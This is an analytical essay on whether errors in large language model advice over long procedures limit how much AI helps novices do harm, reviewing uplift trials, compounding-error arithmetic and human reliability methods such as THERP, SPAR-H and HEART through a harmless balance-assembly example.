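# Does model error over long procedures limit how much AI helps novices do harm?

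## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can guide people through technical procedures that are new to them. Most of this help is harmless or useful. But a few procedures are dangerous, and AI developers, governments and biosecurity researchers have spent several years studying how far a model could guide an untrained person through one. They have focused mostly on biological weapons.

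One reason to think AI gives novices only limited help in doing harm is that models make mistakes. In its simplest form, the argument is that the procedure is long, the model is sometimes wrong, and the user cannot tell when. One serious mistake can ruin the whole attempt, so errors limit what an unskilled user can achieve even if most of the advice is good.

That claim is reasonable, but nobody could test it as stated because it doesn't specify who counts as unskilled, what counts as a mistake or how high the ceiling is. People also use it to defend three different conclusions, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the other two.

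### The terms, with a harmless example

Suppose someone who has never built an instrument buys a kit for a small precision balance and asks a chatbot how to assemble it. The job has thirty steps, including levelling the base, seating the beam on its pivot, wiring the sensor, setting the zero, and checking the readings against reference weights.

A step is the smallest part of a procedure that an analyst scores as right or wrong, and the analyst chooses its size. Seating the beam could count as one step or as four. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial with 153 novices, run for the nonprofit Active Site. The researchers scored four of the tasks as wholes and then again as 22 smaller steps.

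An advice error is a wrong or missing instruction from the model. The chatbot makes one if it mixes up two wires or doesn't tell the builder to let the balance warm up. If the builder connects the wires backwards, that is an execution error, whether or not the instruction was right. Advice errors can be mundane. In a small pilot trial, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), the AI system gave volunteers invented details about the laboratory's own equipment, which confused them badly.

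A fatal error makes the whole procedure fail unless someone finds and corrects it. When someone builds a balance, for example, a scratched casing is not a fatal error. Reversed wires are, but the builder will soon notice the blank display and look for the cause. A mislabelled reference weight is harder to notice, because the balance then gives steady, plausible but false readings, and a beginner has nothing to compare them with.

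The premise that the user "cannot tell when" is about errors like that last one, and it has some support. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices hard computer-based biology problems. Among novices who said they were 100% confident, those with models averaged about 45% accuracy and those with only the internet averaged about 35%. So beginners are poor judges of their own answers, but using models did not make their judgment worse.

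Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice or demonstration and find hard to put into words. The manual for the balance might call for a screw to be "finger-tight", which is enough instruction for someone who has stripped a thread before. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* gives a laboratory example in which a written protocol asks for gentle handling of a liquid, but how gentle depends on the material, the volume and the tool. Tacit knowledge makes the two kinds of error hard to separate. When a beginner overtightens the screw, an analyst could blame the beginner's technique or the chatbot's omission of a warning that an expert would not need.

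A novice is a person with little or no training in the field, but each study sets its own cut-off. Hong and colleagues admitted people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory techniques, but half of them came from biological fields. Zhang and colleagues relied on self-reported backgrounds, and 47 of their 57 participants had a scientific or technical education and could program. Company policies use similar definitions. OpenAI's 2025 framework for dangerous capabilities, quoted in the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, defined a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". Anthropic's policy, as summarized in *CB Threat Models*, gives the example of someone with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. The novices in this debate are often science students, and their results may overstate how well other people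 would do.

Uplift is how much better a user performs with an AI model than with only the internet or other stated resources. Organisations use the word in conflicting ways. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI safety institute uses the word in relation to bad actors and harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for improvements between one model version and the next, with no human in the comparison. The word also implies a gain, but a trial may show that the model had no effect or made people perform worse.

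The same model could also show different uplift depending on the resources it is compared with. In its 2025 threshold, OpenAI compared a model's help with the tools available in 2021. Hong and colleagues compared it with the internet of 2025, with AI tools blocked.

A testable question about the balance would be what share of people who have never built an instrument end up with a balance accurate to a tenth of a gram, given the kit, two weekends and the internet. The test would also measure how much that share changes if they have a particular model as well.

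### Three claims that need separate evidence

The simplest claim is that novices usually fail. A trial in which a large share of novices finished the whole procedure would count against it. The evidence so far supports the claim. In the Active Site trial, 5.2% of participants with access to models completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. But any such figure applies only to the time allowed, since someone who fails in eight weeks might succeed in a year.

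A stronger claim is that novices fail because the model errs. A count of failures cannot show this, since novices with perfect advice might also have failed. The cleanest test would add a group of builders who, instead of the chatbot, get written instructions that an experienced instrument maker has checked line by line. If this group fails as often as the chatbot group, the model's errors are not what stops novices, but if it does far better, the errors matter a great deal. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that trials also test the model with no user. Here, the instrument maker can check the chatbot's thirty instructions and count the errors, unaffected by any user's clumsiness or muddled questions.

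The answer will usually be a matter of degree. Imagine 100 builders, of whom 40 receive a fatal advice error and 50 make a fatal slip of their own. If the two are independent and nobody recovers from either, 30 builders succeed. Perfect advice would raise that to 50, and it would rise to 60 if the builders made no slips. Twenty builders have both problems and would still fail if only one were fixed.

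Something like this mixture appears in the Active Site data. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the transcripts and notebooks from one of the trial's tasks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Of 60 participants with models who got as far as requesting materials, 29 made their last attempt with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The other 31 had plans that would have failed even if carried out perfectly. The models often gave wrong advice in the transcripts, but users contributed to some of the wrong answers, because the models of 2025 also handled poor questions badly. Bad advice about the plan cannot explain why 17 people with workable plans failed.

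The strongest claim is that better models would not change any of this. A rise in completion would count against it if researchers repeated the same trial, with the same sort of novice, on later models. If the advice improved and completion stayed flat, that would support the claim. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found in earlier models. This suggests that the advice has improved, but completion could still lag behind.

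The last two claims are hard to reconcile. If novices fail because the model errs, then a model that errs less should help them, unless something else would stop them at nearly the same point. The claim that better models will change nothing is best supported by the view that advice errors were never the main obstacle. Even then, "nothing" is probably too strong. Olvera regards tacit knowledge as a real barrier today but not a permanent one, and reports that the most sceptical specialists she interviewed expect general-purpose laboratory robots to make such skill transferable eventually.

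### Why a low success rate can go with a large uplift

Uplift can be large even if novices usually fail, and even if they fail because of the model's errors. Suppose one attempt in a thousand succeeds without the model and ten in a thousand succeed with it. The model makes success ten times as likely, though 99% of attempts still fail.

There are two ways to express the gain. Write *p* for the success rate without the model and *q* for the rate with it. Relative uplift is the ratio *q*/*p*, and absolute uplift is the difference *q* − *p*. They can rank the same cases in opposite orders:

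| Success without the model | Success with the model | Relative uplift | Absolute uplift | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts | Attempts that still fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10 times | 0.9 points | 9 | 99% |
| 5% | 17% | 3.4 times | 12 points | 120 | 83% |
| 50% | 90% | 1.8 times | 40 points | 400 | 10% |

A low success rate with the model caps absolute uplift, but it doesn't cap the ratio of that rate to the success rate without the model. If only 1% of users succeed with the model, it cannot have added more than one percentage point.

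The middle row is close to a real result. Zhang and colleagues found that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Their headline figure, 4.16, is an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure in the two groups and so is somewhat higher than the ratio of the success rates. The commentary *Novice Uplift?* objects that the multiplier sounds impressive only because the base rates are low, and that absolute competence stays low. That is a fair complaint about headlines, but twelve more right answers in every hundred is a large gain on questions this hard. The better reason for caution is that the novices were solving problems on a computer, and a right answer there does not show that they could complete the procedure.

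Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio, partly because it can be compared across tasks that are scored differently. When nobody succeeds without the model, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite. They propose treating this case as a warning sign of a "novel capability", something the user could not do at all before. This makes sense if the true success rate without the model is zero, but seeing no successes in a trial is weak evidence of that. If the true rate is 1%, a group of 75 people will have no successes about 47% of the time.

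The same arithmetic shows how easily a trial can miss a large relative gain. Take the tenfold rise from 0.1% to 1% and put 75 people in each group. In roughly 44% of such trials nobody in either group would succeed, and a reader might well conclude that the model made no difference. The Active Site trial had higher success rates than this and still ran into the difficulty. Its ratio for the core sequence was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the completion counts alone are compatible with models cutting success by three quarters or raising it more than two and a half times. One or two lucky participants could have swung the result, as the trial team explain in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

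Official thresholds can also be vague about this. OpenAI's 2025 threshold was whether a model "enables" novices to create known threats, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes this wording because it could mean 0.01% of novices or all of them.

### The main positions

Scholars of weapons programmes tend to emphasise tacit knowledge. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues from the history of such programmes that written protocols have never been enough. She says that AI's instructions can contain critical errors that a non-expert would miss, and that even error-free instructions would not confer laboratory skill or the expertise to adapt them to local conditions. The point about errors weakens as models improve, but the point about skill, on which most of her case rests, need not. She also argues that some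 of the necessary knowledge is held collectively by teams and organisations, so no single person could have all of it.

Evaluators, who test what models can do, are more impressed by the advice. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) describes a test of 322 questions on practical laboratory problems, in which OpenAI's o3 model, now long superseded, scored at the 95th percentile of expert virologists. It infers that skills once confined to a few hundred specialists could be open to hundreds of millions of people. That follows only if untrained users can carry out the advice successfully, which a test of the model alone cannot establish. Some in this camp also think the other side overrates skill as a barrier. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and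 weeks without. They accept that diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years to learn, but doubt that every dangerous outcome requires that skill.

Others think novices are the wrong group to watch. People with some training can ask better questions, catch more of the model's mistakes and supply the manual skills themselves. A dangerous gain would therefore appear among them first, and a trial on beginners would detect it late. If this view is right, the premise that the user cannot tell when the model is wrong fails for the users who matter most.

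## Computing the chance that every step succeeds

The argument from model error assumes that small risks build up over a long procedure. If every step has the same chance of success, independent of the other steps, then the chance that they all succeed is that probability raised to the power of the number of steps.

The balance kit has thirty steps, and *p* now stands for the step reliability, the probability that one step goes right. A share *p* of builders complete the first step, and a share *p* of those complete the second, so *p* × *p* of the original group complete both. After *n* steps the share is *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, 74% of builders would complete all thirty steps without an error, and at 95%, 21% would. If the steps differ in difficulty, the analyst multiplies their separate reliabilities instead, as an engineer does for a machine whose parts must all work.

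| Step reliability | 10 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | Success falls below half at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 4% | 0.5% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 8% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 61% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% | 693 steps |

The last column comes from solving the formula for *n*, the number of steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate how long a task can be before success drops to a chosen level *s*. Setting *p*ⁿ equal to *s* and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(*p*) = ln(*s*), so the length is ln(*s*)/ln(*p*), rounded up to a whole step. For *p* = 0.99 and *s* = 0.5, this gives 68.97, which rounds up to 69. The chance of success is slightly above half for 68 steps and slightly below half for 69.

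When errors are rare, the chance that every step succeeds falls to one half at a length of about 0.69 divided by the error rate per step. If models improve enough to halve their error rate, that length roughly doubles.

### Counting time instead of steps

The analyst chooses the size of a step, and this choice can distort the answer. If the analyst splits "seat the beam" into four steps but leaves *p* at 99%, the predicted success of the balance kit falls from 74% to 72%, although the job hasn't changed. To get the same answer, the analyst would have to give the smaller steps a higher reliability.

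Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoids the problem by measuring tasks in time. A hazard rate is the chance of failing at the next step or minute, given no failure so far. Ord assumes that an AI agent's hazard rate is constant for each minute that a human would need for the task. An hour's work then has the same chance of success whether an analyst treats it as one task or as six ten-minute tasks.

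If an agent's hazard rate is constant, the agent has a half-life *T*, the length of task it completes half the time. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is ½ raised to the power *t*/*T*, so doubling the length of the task squares the probability of success. An agent with a half-life of two hours would complete half of two-hour tasks, a quarter of four-hour tasks and about 6% of eight-hour tasks.

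Ord built this model on results from METR, a research organisation that measures the time horizons of AI agents. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If the hazard rate is constant, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data Ord used, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. That ratio is about a quarter, but the difference from a third is within the noise. A year later, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about twelve hours. By Ord's rule, that model would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a skilled person about ten minutes.

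Ord later changed position, accepting in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) a reanalysis in which every model's hazard rate appeared to fall during a task. The reanalysis adds an exponent, typically about 0.6 for AI agents, to the ratio *t*/*T*. With this exponent, a task four times as long as the 50% horizon would succeed about 20% of the time instead of 6%, and one a quarter as long would succeed 74% of the time instead of 84%.

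However, the hazard may not fall within any single task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant hazard, can produce the same curve, a possibility Ord had raised in a footnote to the original paper. Tasks of similar length do seem to vary a great deal in difficulty. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed on another third.

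Human time is also an imperfect measure of how many chances there are to fail. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, find that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers a rival account that doesn't assume a chain of steps. It treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like a chess player's rating, and explains the data about as well as a model in which errors compound. So the success curve for AI agents is weak evidence that errors compound step by step. The case for using *p*ⁿ on a dangerous procedure has to rest on whether that procedure consists of many steps that must all go right.

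### Splitting each step between the model and the person

An agent in METR's tests does the whole task itself, but a novice with a chatbot needs the right instructions from the model and then has to carry them out. Let *a* be the chance that the advice for a step is right, and *h* the chance that the human executes it correctly. A step that needs both succeeds with probability *a* × *h*, and a procedure of *n* such steps succeeds with probability (*ah*)ⁿ, which equals *a*ⁿ × *h*ⁿ.

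In a hypothetical fifty-step procedure where the advice is right 99% of the time and the execution is right 97% of the time, each step succeeds about 96% of the time, and all fifty succeed in about 13% of attempts. Perfect advice would raise that only to about 22%, because the person would still execute each step correctly only 97% of the time. Flawless execution with the original advice would raise it to about 61%.

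Those two figures are ceilings. However good the model becomes, success cannot exceed *h*ⁿ, and however skilled the person becomes, it cannot exceed *a*ⁿ. Model error is the binding limit only if it gives the lower ceiling, which means only if the advice is less reliable than the execution. Three versions of the fifty-step procedure have almost the same success rate but very different ceilings:

| Advice right | Execution right | Success | Success with perfect advice | Success with perfect execution |
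|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 13% | 22% | 61% |
| 98% | 98% | 13% | 36% | 36% |
| 97% | 99% | 13% | 61% | 22% |

Researchers could not tell these cases apart by counting only completions. Blaming the chatbot for a 13% success rate would be right if its advice was 97% reliable, but mostly wrong at 99%.

The model's errors affect relative uplift even when the person is less reliable than the model. Perfect advice would multiply the chance of success by 1/*a*ⁿ, whatever the value of *h*. In the fifty-step case with 99% reliable advice, that would make success about two thirds more likely. For a user who executes 90% of steps correctly, success would rise from 0.3% to 0.5%, which is only two more successes per thousand attempts.

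The split also leaves out the relationship between *a* and *h*. Better advice might include a warning that stops a beginner from overtightening a screw, so a better model could raise *h* as well. The 22% figure would then understate the possible effect of better advice. The person can also affect the advice, as novices' poor questions sometimes did in the Active Site trial.

The result depends heavily on the 97% figure, which is only illustrative. If the person executed 99.5% of steps correctly, the success rate would be 47% instead of 13%, and perfect advice would raise it to 78%. The chatbot would then be a larger source of error than the person. Without a realistic estimate of how often people make mistakes, we can't tell whether model error is what holds novices back.

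### What happens when the assumptions fail

All these figures assume that the steps are independent and equally reliable, that any error is fatal to the procedure, and that nobody recovers from an error. Sinha and colleagues make the same assumptions to derive their formula and describe the analysis as illustrative. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". Real AI agents sometimes do better than this baseline predicts and sometimes worse.

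For a novice following a procedure, most of the likely departures from the formula's assumptions make success more probable than *p*ⁿ. A safety argument based on the formula will therefore tend to overstate how much errors protect against harm. The main exception is when reliability varies between steps or gets worse as the work goes on.

The formula assumes that steps are independent, so a slip at one does not change the odds at the next. In practice errors cluster, because some people are more careful than others, and clustering raises the chance of a flawless run. Suppose half of users execute 99% of steps correctly and the other half 95%. The average is still 97%, but with perfect advice about 34% of users would complete fifty steps, compared with 22% if everyone were at the average. Nearly nine in ten of the successes would come from the careful half. Success would be less likely than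 the formula predicts if errors were spread more evenly across attempts than they would be by chance, for example if users who took great care early on then had to rush.

Errors can also cause further errors. Sinha and colleagues found that models without built-in reasoning made more mistakes when the conversation already contained their own mistakes. This matters only when some errors are survivable, because otherwise the first error has already ruined the attempt.

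**Assuming constant reliability** can make the answer too high or too low. Steps usually differ in difficulty, and putting their average reliability into *p*ⁿ gives too high a figure. If 29 of the balance kit's thirty steps go right 99.5% of the time and the other goes right half the time, the average is 97.85%. The formula gives a 52% chance of success, but multiplying the separate reliabilities gives 43%.

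Reliability may also change during the work, as people improve with practice or get tired. Zhao tested whether the same steps become harder for a model when they belong to a longer task. An open model, Qwen3-8B, worked through 100 chains of simple arithmetic, eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. Squaring the short-task rate of 87% would predict that about 76% of runs get all 48 steps right, but only 72% were still correct halfway through. Zhao attributes most of the drop to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, so other kinds of task may not show it. The experiment is still a reason not to apply a reliability measured on short tasks to long ones.

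Multiplying the success rates of all fifty steps assumes that an error at any step ruins the result. Suppose only ten of the steps can ruin it. If each step has a 99% chance of correct advice and a 97% chance of correct execution, the chance of success rises from 13% to about 67%. The exponent should therefore be the number of steps that can ruin the attempt, which may be much smaller than the number in the instructions.

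**No recovery.** Correcting errors normally raises the chance of success too. A person who noticed and corrected half of all errors in the fifty-step procedure would succeed about 37% of the time instead of 13%. But checking can also introduce mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their running totals, some made new arithmetic errors while recalculating. A beginner who wrongly suspects a correct step may undo it. How much recovery helps also depends on whether an error leaves a sign that a beginner would recognise. Reversed wires leave such a sign, but a mislabelled reference weight does not.

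## Estimating a person's error rate with human reliability analysis

Human reliability analysis is a family of methods that engineers have used since the 1960s to estimate how often people make mistakes in real jobs. These methods might give us a realistic figure to replace the illustrative 97%. Their basic unit is the human error probability, the estimated chance that a person gets a given step wrong under given conditions. Subtracting it from one gives *h*, the chance that the person executes the step correctly.

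Reviewers have counted dozens of these methods. THERP, SPAR-H and HEART are among the best known. All three have published multipliers for inexperience, which an analyst could try to use to estimate how often a novice would make an error.

### From weapons assembly to nuclear plants

THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, is the oldest formal method. *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) traces it to a paper that Alan Swain presented at a symposium in 1962. Swain worked at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, and published an early description of the method in *A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis* (Swain, 1963). Through the 1960s his group collected data on human error, mainly to make nuclear weapons assembly more reliable. He then adapted the method to nuclear power for a major 1975 US study of reactor risk. After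 the Three Mile Island meltdown in 1979, a refined version became central to how the US regulator judged plant safety.

The regulator wanted a number for human error because a plant's risk assessment, which combines the chances that pumps, valves and power supplies fail, would be badly incomplete without the operators. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, made fairly modest claims for their numbers. They considered the numbers good enough for comparing different equipment and procedures within a plant, and for "gross comparisons among plants". The final edition, Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, was also meant to help users spot equipment and written procedures that make mistakes more likely.

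The method covers only honest mistakes, not sabotage. That doesn't rule it out for studying misuse, because someone with bad intentions still wants each step to go right.

### How THERP works

*A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) describes how to do such an analysis. The analyst visits the plant, talks or walks through the procedure with the people who do it, and breaks it into steps. For each step, the analyst lists the likely errors. An error of omission is leaving the step out, and an error of commission is doing it wrongly, for example by turning the wrong switch.

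The analyst then draws an event tree. Each possible error is a fork, with success on the left branch and failure on the right, and the chance of getting everything right is the product of the probabilities down the left side. In one of Bell and Swain's examples, a supervisor has to remember to order a set of tasks, and an operator then has to remember three jobs on three different levels of the plant. Each of these four things has a 1% chance of being forgotten, so everything gets done about 96% of the time (0.99⁴, the same multiplication as in *p*ⁿ).

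The base probabilities come from the handbook's tables. Bell and Swain use these, among others:

| Error | Base probability |
|---|---|
| Skipping an item in a long written procedure with no boxes to tick | 1% |
| Misreading a value from a graph | 1% |
| Misreading a value from a dial | 0.3% |
| Choosing the wrong control from a group of similar ones, told apart only by labels | 0.3% |
| Choosing the wrong control from a group arranged by function | 0.1% |
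| Misreading a digital display | 0.1% |
| Turning a two-position switch the wrong way | 0.01% |

Most of these have an error factor of three, which means that about 90% of real situations should fall between one third of the base probability and three times it. For skipping an item, the range is from about 0.3% to 3%. Bell and Swain say that the ranges come from judgment, not statistics. If a person had to remember fifty such items over a long procedure, the chance of skipping none of them would be 85% at the low end of the range and 22% at the high end.

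Next, the analyst adjusts the base probability for performance shaping factors, which are conditions such as inexperience or stress that raise or lower it. The 1983 handbook has a table of multipliers for stress and skill together:

| Stress | Type of task | Skilled worker | Novice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Any | ×2 | ×2 |
| Optimum | Step by step | ×1 | ×1 |
| Optimum | Dynamic | ×1 | ×2 |
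| Moderately high | Step by step | ×2 | ×4 |
| Moderately high | Dynamic | ×5 | ×10 |
| Extremely high | Step by step | ×5 | ×10 |
| Extremely high | Dynamic, or diagnosis | 25% chance of error | 50% chance of error |

In a dynamic task, the worker has to monitor several things and make decisions instead of following a list. Very low stress doubles the error rate because bored people stop paying attention.

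Surprisingly, a novice who calmly follows written steps gets no penalty (second row). With a base error rate of 1% per step, novices and skilled workers would both complete fifty steps about 61% of the time. Under moderately high stress, the skilled worker's success rate would fall to 36% and the novice's to 13%.

THERP defines a novice as someone with less than six months' experience of the task, but the handbook assumes that novices already hold any licence or certificate the job requires. The table therefore does not cover people with no training.

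Before combining the probabilities, the analyst also allows for links between steps and for the chance that someone notices and corrects an error.

### SPAR-H, with a worked example

Looking up each error in the handbook takes time and training. SPAR-H, which US researchers developed from THERP, simplifies this by having the analyst classify each step as an action, such as restarting a pump, or a diagnosis, such as working out whether to restart it. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (Kelly and Boring, 2009), a set of course slides for the US nuclear regulator, gives base error probabilities of 0.1% for an action and 1% for a diagnosis.

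The analyst multiplies the base figure by up to eight performance shaping factors. They are available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the design of the equipment, fitness for duty, and work processes. These are some of the multipliers:

| Condition | Action | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Low experience or training | ×3 | ×10 |
| High experience or training | ×0.5 | ×0.5 |
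| High stress | ×2 | ×2 |
| Highly complex task | ×5 | ×5 |
| Procedures available but poor | ×5 | ×5 |
| Procedures incomplete | ×20 | ×20 |
| Barely adequate time | ×10 | ×10 |
| Extra time | ×0.1 | ×0.1 |

In one of the course's exercises, operators have to restore a plant's service water. They have just enough time (×10), stress is high (×2) and the task is highly complex (×5). Multiplied together, these factors raise the error rate for an action from the 0.1% base rate to 10%.

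The same arithmetic works for five steps of assembling the balance kit. Four are actions: levelling the base, seating the beam, wiring the sensor and setting the zero. The fifth is a diagnosis, in which the builder compares the readings with the reference weights and decides whether something is wrong with the assembly. The calculation uses the base error rates for a skilled builder and applies the multipliers for low experience for an inexperienced one. As before, it assumes that the steps are independent and that nobody corrects an error.

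| Conditions | Builder | Error per action | Error in the diagnosis | All five steps right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good instructions, normal stress | Skilled | 0.1% | 1% | 98.6% |
| Good instructions, normal stress | Inexperienced | 0.3% | 10% | 88.9% |
| Poor instructions, normal stress | Skilled | 0.5% | 5% | 93.1% |
| Poor instructions, normal stress | Inexperienced | 1.5% | 50% | 47.1% |
| Poor instructions, high stress | Skilled | 1% | 10% | 86.5% |
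| Poor instructions, high stress | Inexperienced | 2.9% | 50.3% | 44.2% |

Inexperience alone makes failure about eight times as likely, and poor instructions alone make it about five times as likely. The two effects multiply, so an inexperienced builder with poor instructions fails 38 times as often as a skilled builder with good ones.

High stress barely changes the inexperienced builder's result in the last row, but this is an artefact of the method. Simple multiplication would have put the chance of a wrong diagnosis at 100%. To avoid such results, SPAR-H includes a correction that analysts apply when three or more factors are unfavourable. Here, the correction cancels nearly all of the effect of the extra stress.

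Nearly all of the inexperienced builder's risk of failure comes from the diagnosis. With poor instructions, this builder would get the four actions right 94% of the time, so a chatbot that reliably made the diagnosis would double the success rate. If the multipliers are roughly right, beginners are weakest at the kind of step that a model could do for them.

It is hard to check whether SPAR-H's multipliers are right. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* notes that the method's source documents do not clearly explain where the multipliers came from, and tries to explain their origins. Analysts generally trace them to THERP, but the data behind THERP's figures are not well documented either.

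### HEART and the choice of multiplier

J. C. Williams proposed the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) in Britain in 1985 for use in any industry. The analyst first chooses one of nine generic task types. In the original table, a totally unfamiliar task done at speed with no real idea of the consequences has a 55% chance of error. A complex task that needs a high level of understanding and skill has a 16% chance. Changing the state of a system by following procedures, with some checking, has a 0.3% chance.

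The analyst then picks from 38 error-producing conditions, each with a maximum multiplier. Unfamiliarity with the situation has the largest, at 17, followed by a shortage of time at 11. Poor or ambiguous feedback has a multiplier of 4. Inexperience has only 3, but HEART's example is a newly qualified tradesman, so here too the inexperienced person has finished training.

A condition rarely applies in full, so the analyst also estimates what proportion of it is present. The error rate is then multiplied by (maximum − 1) × proportion + 1. For a builder wiring the balance from instructions, the base error rate might be 0.3%. If the analyst judges that a tenth of the maximum unfamiliarity applies, the multiplier is 2.6 and the error rate is 0.8%. If the analyst judges that half applies, the multiplier is 9 and the error rate is 2.7%. Over fifty such steps, the predicted chance of success is 68%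 under the first judgment and 25% under the second, and there is no rule for choosing between them.

Conditions can also overlap. Someone who has never built an instrument is both unfamiliar with the job and inexperienced, and applying both conditions in full multiplies the error rate by 51. Adding poor feedback, also in full, raises the multiplier to 204 and the chance of error at a single step to 61%. An analyst could defend each choice separately, but multiplying them together probably counts the same weakness more than once.

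HEART's multipliers have had a more public review than SPAR-H's. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, searched about 25,000 papers and other sources and found 180 papers with usable error data from suitable participants. They concluded that 32 of the 38 conditions were fit for purpose. This is weaker support than it appears, because they kept a multiplier if they found new evidence for it or if they found nothing to challenge it, and because Williams developed the method under review. Still, they did change six multipliers, including the one for high emotional stress, which rose from 1.3 to 2. Even the effect of stress is unsettled, since THERP and SPAR-H both allow a multiplier of up to 5 for a skilled worker under extreme stress.

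### What the methods imply for a long procedure

The three methods can be compared by applying each one to a fifty-step procedure in which every step is an action and every error is fatal:

| Method and assumption | Error per step | All fifty steps right |
|---|---|---|
| SPAR-H, low experience | 0.3% | 86% |
| HEART, full inexperience | 0.9% | 64% |
| THERP, novice, optimum stress | 1% | 61% |
| THERP, novice, moderately high stress | 4% | 13% |
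| HEART, full unfamiliarity | 5.1% | 7% |
| HEART, full unfamiliarity and inexperience | 15.3% | 0.02% |

The THERP rows use the base rate for skipping a written item, and the HEART rows use the task type with a base error rate of 0.3%. Other choices would change the figures, but probably not enough to make the two methods agree.

The earlier assumption of a 3% execution error rate is within this range, but so are published figures that would reverse the conclusion. If the model's advice is right 99% of the time, its errors cap success over fifty steps at 61%. If SPAR-H's estimate is right, the person's errors cap success at 86%, so the model's errors limit success more. If HEART's figure for full unfamiliarity is right, the person's errors cap success at 7%, and even perfect advice would hardly help.

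### How well the tables fit a beginner with a chatbot

The methods come from nuclear plants, but that alone is not a reason to dismiss them. Bell and Swain explain that most of THERP's probabilities had already been extrapolated from similar tasks in other settings, on the reasoning that reading a dial is much the same job anywhere. Analysts have since applied HEART to radiotherapy data entry, railways and the transport of radioactive material. But the people in those settings are nearly always trained, and that difference from novices matters more than the difference in industry.

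THERP's standard error rates are for licensed staff with at least six months in their current position, working under normal conditions in reasonable light and comfort, without protective clothing. The rates also apply to work with an average level of administrative control, so somebody is supervising it. A novice working alone with a chatbot would meet few of these conditions. The analyst can adjust for some of the differences, but the larger they are, the more the result depends on the analyst's judgment.

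THERP leaves out some of the errors a beginner is likely to make. Its tables mostly cover skipping steps, misreading and choosing the wrong control, and its analysts only occasionally consider actions the procedure never called for. Trained operators seldom improvise, but a beginner might well do so. The tables also cover few errors caused by a lack of tacit knowledge. They include a probability for selecting the wrong switch but nothing comparable for overtightening a screw because the builder didn't know what "finger-tight" meant. Both gaps would make the estimated error rates for novices too low.

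SPAR-H divides the error rate by ten when a person has extra time, which more than cancels its penalty for inexperience at an action. Operators responding to an accident may have minutes, whereas a hobbyist building a balance has all weekend. An unhurried beginner would then have an error rate of 0.03%, compared with 0.1% for a trained operator with a normal amount of time. That is hard to believe for work that needs practised manual skill, but more plausible for steps where the main danger is forgetting or misreading something, since a person with time can go back and check.

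These methods also assume that a written procedure exists and that the question is whether people follow it. An analyst could treat a chatbot's advice as a poor procedure, for which SPAR-H multiplies the error rate by five, or as an incomplete one, for which it multiplies the rate by twenty. But the formula (*ah*)ⁿ already counts wrong instructions in *a*, so raising the person's error rate for the same reason would count them twice. The multiplier makes sense only for advice that is correct but confusing. None of the three methods has an entry for a beginner who has to decide whether to believe instructions that may be wrong.

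The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has acknowledged that many conventional methods lack the data to cover newer technology in its own field, such as digital controls. Its more recent method, IDHEAS, draws on a large review of human error data from nuclear and other work. More such data would help with any new setting, but it would not by itself supply an error rate for novices using AI.

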